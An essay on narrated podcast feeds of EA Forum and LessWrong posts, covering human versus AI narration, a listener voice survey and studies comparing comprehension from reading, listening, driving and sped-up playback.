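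Others came to accept the AI narration. One EA Forum listener wrote that the voice was growing on them and was nearly as easy to understand as a person, though less pleasant. Another said machine readings took more concentration, so they would listen to one only if the post interested them a great deal. On LessWrong, someone with declining eyesight was delighted, having tried to convert web pages to audio on their own and run into many of the problems that the rewriting rules address. For that listener, a passable reading of every post was more useful than a good reading of three posts a week. These comments don't show how many listeners left or joined, which would require download figures from before and after the change.

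By early 2024 the podcast carried both human and machine narrations. In LessWrong's feed, Walker's episodes had the label "[HUMAN VOICE]" and a request for regular donations through Patreon. They usually came out after the machine version of the same post. His reading of a long report on catastrophic AI risk came out three days after the machine version and was 16 minutes shorter. His reading of a short story by Gabriel Mukobi came out 51 days after the machine version.

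In April 2024, Walker wrote in *Things Solenoid Narrates*, under the name Solenoid, that AI was already sharply reducing the value of his work. He expected human narration to become essentially redundant within one to two years, except when done by celebrities or by authors reading their own writing, which he said was very popular. He planned to keep reading the curated posts for as long as the Patreon income justified the time.

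### The voice survey

Machine voices improved quickly, and some listeners thought the forums were falling behind. One had listened to an audiobook for about 15 minutes before a glitch revealed that the narrator was an AI, and asked for something similar. The team replied that Azure was still the best choice overall, given its cost, speed, reliability and control over details, but that they expected to switch when a better service appeared.

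In *EA Forum audio*, posted on 10 December 2024, peterhartree asked listeners to compare the existing voice, Ryan, with three new ones. The same survey appeared on LessWrong as *LessWrong audio*. Listeners had six days to vote. Hartree had chosen candidates with similar accuracy and emphasis, so the choice was mainly a matter of taste.

Preferences varied widely. Ryan and a voice called Echo tied for first place, but their lead was not statistically significant. In February 2025 Hartree decided to keep Ryan, partly because regular listeners had got used to it. Ryan was also the least expressive of the four voices, and Hartree had found some evidence that less expressive voices are easier to understand at high speed. He was responding to Ozzie Gooen, a commenter who cared most about how a voice sounded at double speed or faster.

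The result is weak evidence of whether people dislike machine narration, because anyone who had stopped listening because of Ryan was unlikely to vote, and the list included no human voice. According to Hartree, people also disagree about human voices, and the same narrators had drawn "love letters" and "hate mail" in surprisingly similar proportions.

### The feeds in late 2026

Both LessWrong feeds were still running in 2026. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* lists 740 episodes by early February, or about 17 a month since the launch. The feed then released 11 episodes in the week of 16 to 22 November, each within about two days of the post. LessWrong had kept the threshold at 125 karma, so a busier site with more voters produces more episodes. The 11 episodes last almost three and a half hours in total, which is long for a feed meant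 for people who don't want to hear every post.

In late August 2026, TYPE III AUDIO still listed the EA Forum feed but showed no recent episodes beside it. The same was true of some other feeds on the list, so this doesn't show that the EA Forum feed had stopped.

By then the company was narrating much more than forum posts. Its narrations included research from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It also narrated the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter on AI in China, the magazine AI Frontiers, and Sentinel's weekly reports on global risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long posts on AI news appear on LessWrong, had a separate feed. Hartree also made a collection of episodes about a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Some pieces appear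 on two feeds, such as an independent investigation of that incident, which came out on the LessWrong feed on 26 August and on Redwood's the next day.

Human readings of curated posts seem to have ended. A copy of LessWrong's podcast on the directory TuneIn has several from 12 April 2024, including Carlsmith's reading of his own essay, and none after that, but the copy uses an old feed address and may lack later ones. All 11 episodes from November 2026 credit TYPE III AUDIO, and none has the old label for a human voice. At three to six hours of work per finished hour of audio, a person would have needed between 10 and 21 hours that week to read all 11, compared with three to six hours for three curated posts of average length.

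## Who listens, and how much they learn

The projects published few audience figures, so most of the evidence about listeners comes from comments under the announcements. Most commenters already read the forums and wanted to take in more, and some find reading hard. Newcomers might also discover the forums through a podcast, but they rarely comment, and the only hints of them come from surveys.

### Three audiences

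One listener to the Nonlinear Library heard six posts at 5 a.m. while walking a baby to sleep, and called this "very good for parental mental health". The listener who had swapped "more vapid listening" for the library estimated that it added 10 to 20 hours of material a week. At normal speed, that is 90,000 to 180,000 words, the length of one or two novels. Audio lets such people take in posts at times when they can't read.

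Audio can be the main way for people who find reading hard to take in posts. The LessWrong user with declining eyesight already listened to much of what they "read". Under the same announcement by peterhartree and colleagues, an author hoped that a dyslexic friend would finally be able to hear the author's posts. Another commenter could follow audio for more than eight hours a day but lost focus within an hour of reading, because scanning the words, unlike thinking about the content, took effort.

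A model from reading research fits these accounts. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, sets out the "simple view of reading", in which comprehension is the product of two skills:

reading comprehension = decoding × language comprehension

Reading comprehension is the product of decoding, which means turning printed words into language, and understanding that language. Someone who decodes badly will therefore understand little of a page, even if they follow speech well. Audio removes the need to decode, so results for fluent readers are a poor guide to how much people who decode badly gain from listening.

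There is little evidence on newcomers. According to *EA Survey 2022*, people most often first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew (22.6%), from 80,000 Hours (13.5%), or from a book, article or blog post (13.1%). Podcasts had become more common as a first contact and LessWrong less so. But "podcasts" includes interview shows, which a stranger is much more likely to find by chance than a feed of narrated forum posts. Narration seems more useful as a second step, for people who have already found effective altruism. One commenter, for example, asked Nonlinear to record the reading list of an introductory course on the subject.

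Most of these comments come from enthusiasts, since someone who gave up after two episodes would seldom return to the announcement to say so. The comments show that a few people gained a great deal, but they can't be used to judge how much the typical listener gains.

### Doubts about passive listening

DirectedEvolution had also proposed a narration service, but doubted that audio would help people learn much faster. In a comment on Woods and Ace's post, DirectedEvolution called the idea that the mind is a sponge misleading. Someone learning from a difficult text rereads confusing sentences, scrolls up to see how a point fits the whole, looks at diagrams, follows links and stops to think. Someone listening while doing something else can do almost none of this.

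Other commenters said that whether audio suited them depended on the subject or the listener. TekhneMakre would never listen to a maths book but almost always preferred history in audio. Gunnar_Zarncke read better and faster than they listened, and warned that anyone who absorbs audio without concentrating should make sure it fits their values. mikbp loved listening but worried about filling every chore with it, because modern life leaves few other chances for the mind to wander.

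*What Are the Real-World Podcast-Listening Habits of Medical Professionals?* (Roland, Thoma and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of how often people pause and go back. In the study, 241 health workers and students listened to eight medical podcasts of about 20 minutes each and filled in a questionnaire after every one. Depending on the episode, only 20% to 29% did nothing else while listening. Driving was the most common other activity, followed by chores. Between 10% and 49% replayed a passage, most often because they knew they had missed something. Between 19% and 37% paused, usually because they were interrupted, and at most 6% took notes. Yet 79% had given learning core material as a reason for listening to podcasts.

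Listeners go back more than DirectedEvolution's comment would suggest, but few of them study. They were volunteers who knew a questionnaire was coming, which might have made them more careful than usual.

### Reading and listening compared

Psychologists have often given one group a text to read and another group the same text to hear, then tested both. *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) combined 46 such studies with 4,687 participants. Its results are given as effect sizes (g). An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores spread. A positive g here means readers did better. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one found if reading and listening were equal, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

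| Comparison | g | p |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | 0.049 |
| Experimenters set the reading pace | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Questions about what the text states | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| General comprehension | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Questions about what the text implies | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Overall, there was no reliable difference in comprehension between readers and listeners. People who heard a text could recall what it stated as well as people who had read it. Readers did better on inferential comprehension, which means grasping what a text implies (g = 0.36). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader would score above about 64% of listeners on this measure.

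This matters for argumentative posts because much of their content is in how the claims connect. For example, a post might argue early on that a model is safe because it passed a certain test, then say 2,000 words later that models can recognise such tests. A listener may remember both statements without noticing that the second undermines the first, while a reader who vaguely senses a conflict can scroll up and check.

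The advantage of self-paced reading also supports this, although its p-value of 0.049 is only just below the threshold for significance. In her later paper, Clinton-Lisell notes that none of the studies let listeners control the pace. Podcast apps let people pause and rewind, so an attentive listener may lose less than these figures suggest, but someone who is washing dishes probably won't do either.

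A newer experiment used the same speech service as the forums. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, gave health texts to 487 online workers, either in writing or in a Microsoft Azure voice. Readers answered more questions correctly for every source they report:

| Source | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Lay summaries of medical papers | 72% | 69% |
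| WebMD, a health website | 75% | 55% |
| Instructions for patients | 86% | 66% |
| *BMJ*, a medical journal | 76% | 58% |

The gaps of 18 to 20 points are large but may be unreliable. It is unclear from the published method whether readers could still see the text while answering, which would have given them an open-book test. Listeners who spoke only English at home averaged 28%, compared with 66% for those who rarely spoke it there. Half the questions were true-or-false, so guessing should produce more than 25%. Some of the audio group were therefore probably not listening, which is a risk with workers who earn 50 cents a task.

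### Wandering attention

Listeners may also do worse because their minds drift. *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* (Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek, 2013) tested this with 211 students and three passages from Bill Bryson's popular science book *A Short History of Nearly Everything*. Each student read one passage silently, read another aloud, and listened to Bryson read a third. When prompted on screen, up to ten times per passage, they reported whether their minds had been wandering.

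Students' minds were wandering on 51% of occasions while they listened and 36% while they read silently. Their minds wandered least when they read aloud. On a true-or-false memory test, listeners scored about six or seven percentage points below silent readers. The experiment produced nearly the same result in two separate groups of students, which makes this one of the more dependable findings here.

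The listeners had to keep their eyes on a blank white screen, though, and few people listen to podcasts that way. A dull task such as washing up might help people pay attention better than a blank screen does, or it might distract them from the passage, and the experiment can't show which.

*When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* (Steindorf, Pink and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller gap. The researchers gave 175 people a Sherlock Holmes story in German to read or hear, and added noise for half of each group. Without noise, participants' minds had wandered on 16% of checks during reading and 19% during listening. With noise, the figures were 22% and 28%. The difference between reading and listening was not statistically significant (p = 0.094).

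Readers still did better on factual questions, with about 10 correct out of 12 compared with 9 for listeners when there was no noise. They couldn't reread, because the text appeared in snippets of about 29 words, timed to match the recording, so rereading can't explain the whole advantage of reading. Readers and listeners didn't differ significantly on inference, which seems to contradict the meta-analysis, but the test had only two inference questions.

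Noise lowered listeners' scores by 1.3 correct answers out of 12, more than the 0.9 lost by listening instead of reading. The noise was a steady hiss about as loud as the narrator. That is harsher than the noise in most kitchens, but a listener beside a running tap or on a motorway has a similar problem.

### Listening at the wheel

The studies described so far tested people who had nothing else to do while listening. *The impact of driving versus undistracted listening on podcast knowledge acquisition* (Jabbari, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) compared listening with and without driving in 19 resident physicians (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 22 undergraduates from outside medicine. Everyone heard one half-hour podcast about medical papers at a desk and another while driving in a simulator, partly on empty country roads and partly in a city with traffic lights, pedestrians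 and other cars. They took a test of about 60 questions after each podcast, and another test a month later. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| | Desk | Country driving | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, at once | 55.1% | 49.5% | 38.2% |
| Undergraduates, a month later | 36.2% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| Residents, at once | 70.9% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Residents, a month later | 58.1% | 63.9% | 62.9% |

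The researchers found no significant overall effect of driving and concluded that it does not compromise learning from a podcast. An earlier trial by some of the same team, on residents' real commutes, reached the same conclusion. But the new study's published statistics imply a p-value between 0.05 and 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. When people took the test immediately, they also did significantly worse after city driving than after country driving.

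The undergraduates' scores are even lower after a correction for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, the share they knew was (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. That gives 40% at the desk and 18% in the city, so city driving cut what they learned by more than half.

These numbers are imprecise because so few people took part. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating the desk and city scores as independent, gives a loss from city driving of between 8 and 25 percentage points for the undergraduates. For the residents, the range is from a gain of 2 points to a loss of about 10. Picking out the widest gap in a table also tends to exaggerate it. A trial this small can detect a large loss but could miss a moderate one, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that driving is harmless.

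Regular forum readers, who know the jargon, are presumably more like the residents, and newcomers more like the undergraduates. The trial also found no significant difference between residents and undergraduates in how much driving affected learning, but Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small to find one.

A month later, the undergraduates scored about 36% in every condition, and Jabbari and colleagues took the equal scores as a sign that long-term memory survives distraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 36% is not far above guessing, and people who have forgotten most of a podcast will score about the same wherever they heard it.

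*A Multimodal Evaluation of Podcast Learning, Retention, and Electroencephalographically Measured Attention* (Wolpaw, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for podcasts. Sixty-one medical students and residents studied one topic from a textbook chapter, one from a podcast while sitting, and one from a podcast while on a treadmill. In a test straight afterwards, both podcast groups scored higher than the readers on allergic reactions and liver physiology, but there was no difference on statistics. Four weeks later, the only significant advantage left was for people who had heard about allergic reactions on the treadmill. Recordings of brain activity showed no difference in attention.

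One of the researchers had made the podcasts, however, and they were not readings of the textbook. The trial therefore compared a talk written for listeners with a textbook chapter. It did not test forum-style narration, which reads aloud text written for the page. Walking on a treadmill also demands far less attention than driving through a city.

### Faster playback

Forum narrations run at about 150 words a minute, half the speed at which the EA Forum assumes people read. A 3,000-word post takes 10 minutes to read and 20 to hear, or 10 at double speed. Several commenters on Woods and Ace's post said they avoid audio because it is slow.

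*Facilitating or hindering learning* (Huang, Du and Yang, 2025) combined the results of 12 papers on sped-up teaching videos. Faster playback lowered scores for remembering the material (g = −0.41) and for applying it to new problems (g = −0.50). These averages may be too pessimistic, because Huang and colleagues describe one of the 12 papers as finding no significant effect of speed but include it in their calculations with very large effects of −1.62 and −1.17.

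Another meta-analysis from the same year, of 24 studies of recorded lectures, examined playback speeds separately. *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time* (Moul, 2025) reports that the losses were small and not significant on their own at 1.25 and 1.5 times normal speed, but moderate to large above double speed. The losses were also greater in older people.

Both meta-analyses concern video, where slides and a visible speaker can help a viewer keep up. Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) included audio without visuals in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio*. In four experiments, they found no loss of comprehension at up to 2.5 times normal speed, although they advise against going above double. Visual material helped most at high speeds. Phone calls, texts and email alerts did not lower scores at normal or double speed.

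These studies suggest that playing a lecture at 1.5 times normal speed is unlikely to reduce learning much, but that double speed might. Speeding up a dense post is probably riskier, because writers repeat themselves less than lecturers do.

### Reading and listening together

Woods recommends following the text while the audio plays, which she finds less tiring than reading alone and better at holding her attention. The players on the forums' own pages make this easy. In Clinton-Lisell's later meta-analysis of 30 studies and 1,945 people, reading while listening improved comprehension slightly compared with reading alone (g = 0.18). The benefit came from studies in which the experimenter controlled the pace of reading (g = 0.41). There was no reliable gain when people read at their own pace, as they do on a forum (g = 0.06).

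That doesn't refute Woods, whose main claim was about effort. The experiments measured how well people understood a text, not whether they would have finished it unprompted, and the median visit to an EA Forum post lasts a minute. Clinton-Lisell also left out people with learning disabilities, for whom an earlier meta-analysis found that added audio helps. The dyslexic friend might gain from reading and listening at once.

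### Compared with not reading at all

None of these experiments used posts about AI alignment. They used popular science, a detective story, health advice and medical teaching, most of it shorter or easier than a typical alignment post. *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles* (Stadler, Richters and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial that comes closer in difficulty, with 60 resident physicians, one technical paper and one case report. The researchers expected listening to fall further behind reading on the technical paper. But their podcasts are 15-minute conversations between two AI voices, so the trial will test summaries rather than narration.

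One commenter told Woods and Ace that audio still makes sense on a walk or a drive, when nobody could read a book anyway. The relevant comparison is then with music or silence, and the evidence suggests that people do learn from listening. In Wolpaw and colleagues' trial, people knew more about statistics after the podcast than before it, including those on the treadmill, and the gain was still there four weeks later.

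The reply is weaker for people who would otherwise have read the post, as the Nonlinear Library's impact calculation also showed. It is also weaker for posts whose value lies in following the argument closely, because half-remembering a conclusion and repeating it with confidence can be worse than never having come across it.

Some listeners deal with poorer retention by treating audio as a first pass. Dahlgren, in *Analytic podcast-listening*, retains less from narrated blog posts than from reading them but usually gets the gist, and finds listening most useful for choosing which posts to read. This approach doesn't require remembering much, but it does depend on going back to read the posts that deserve it.
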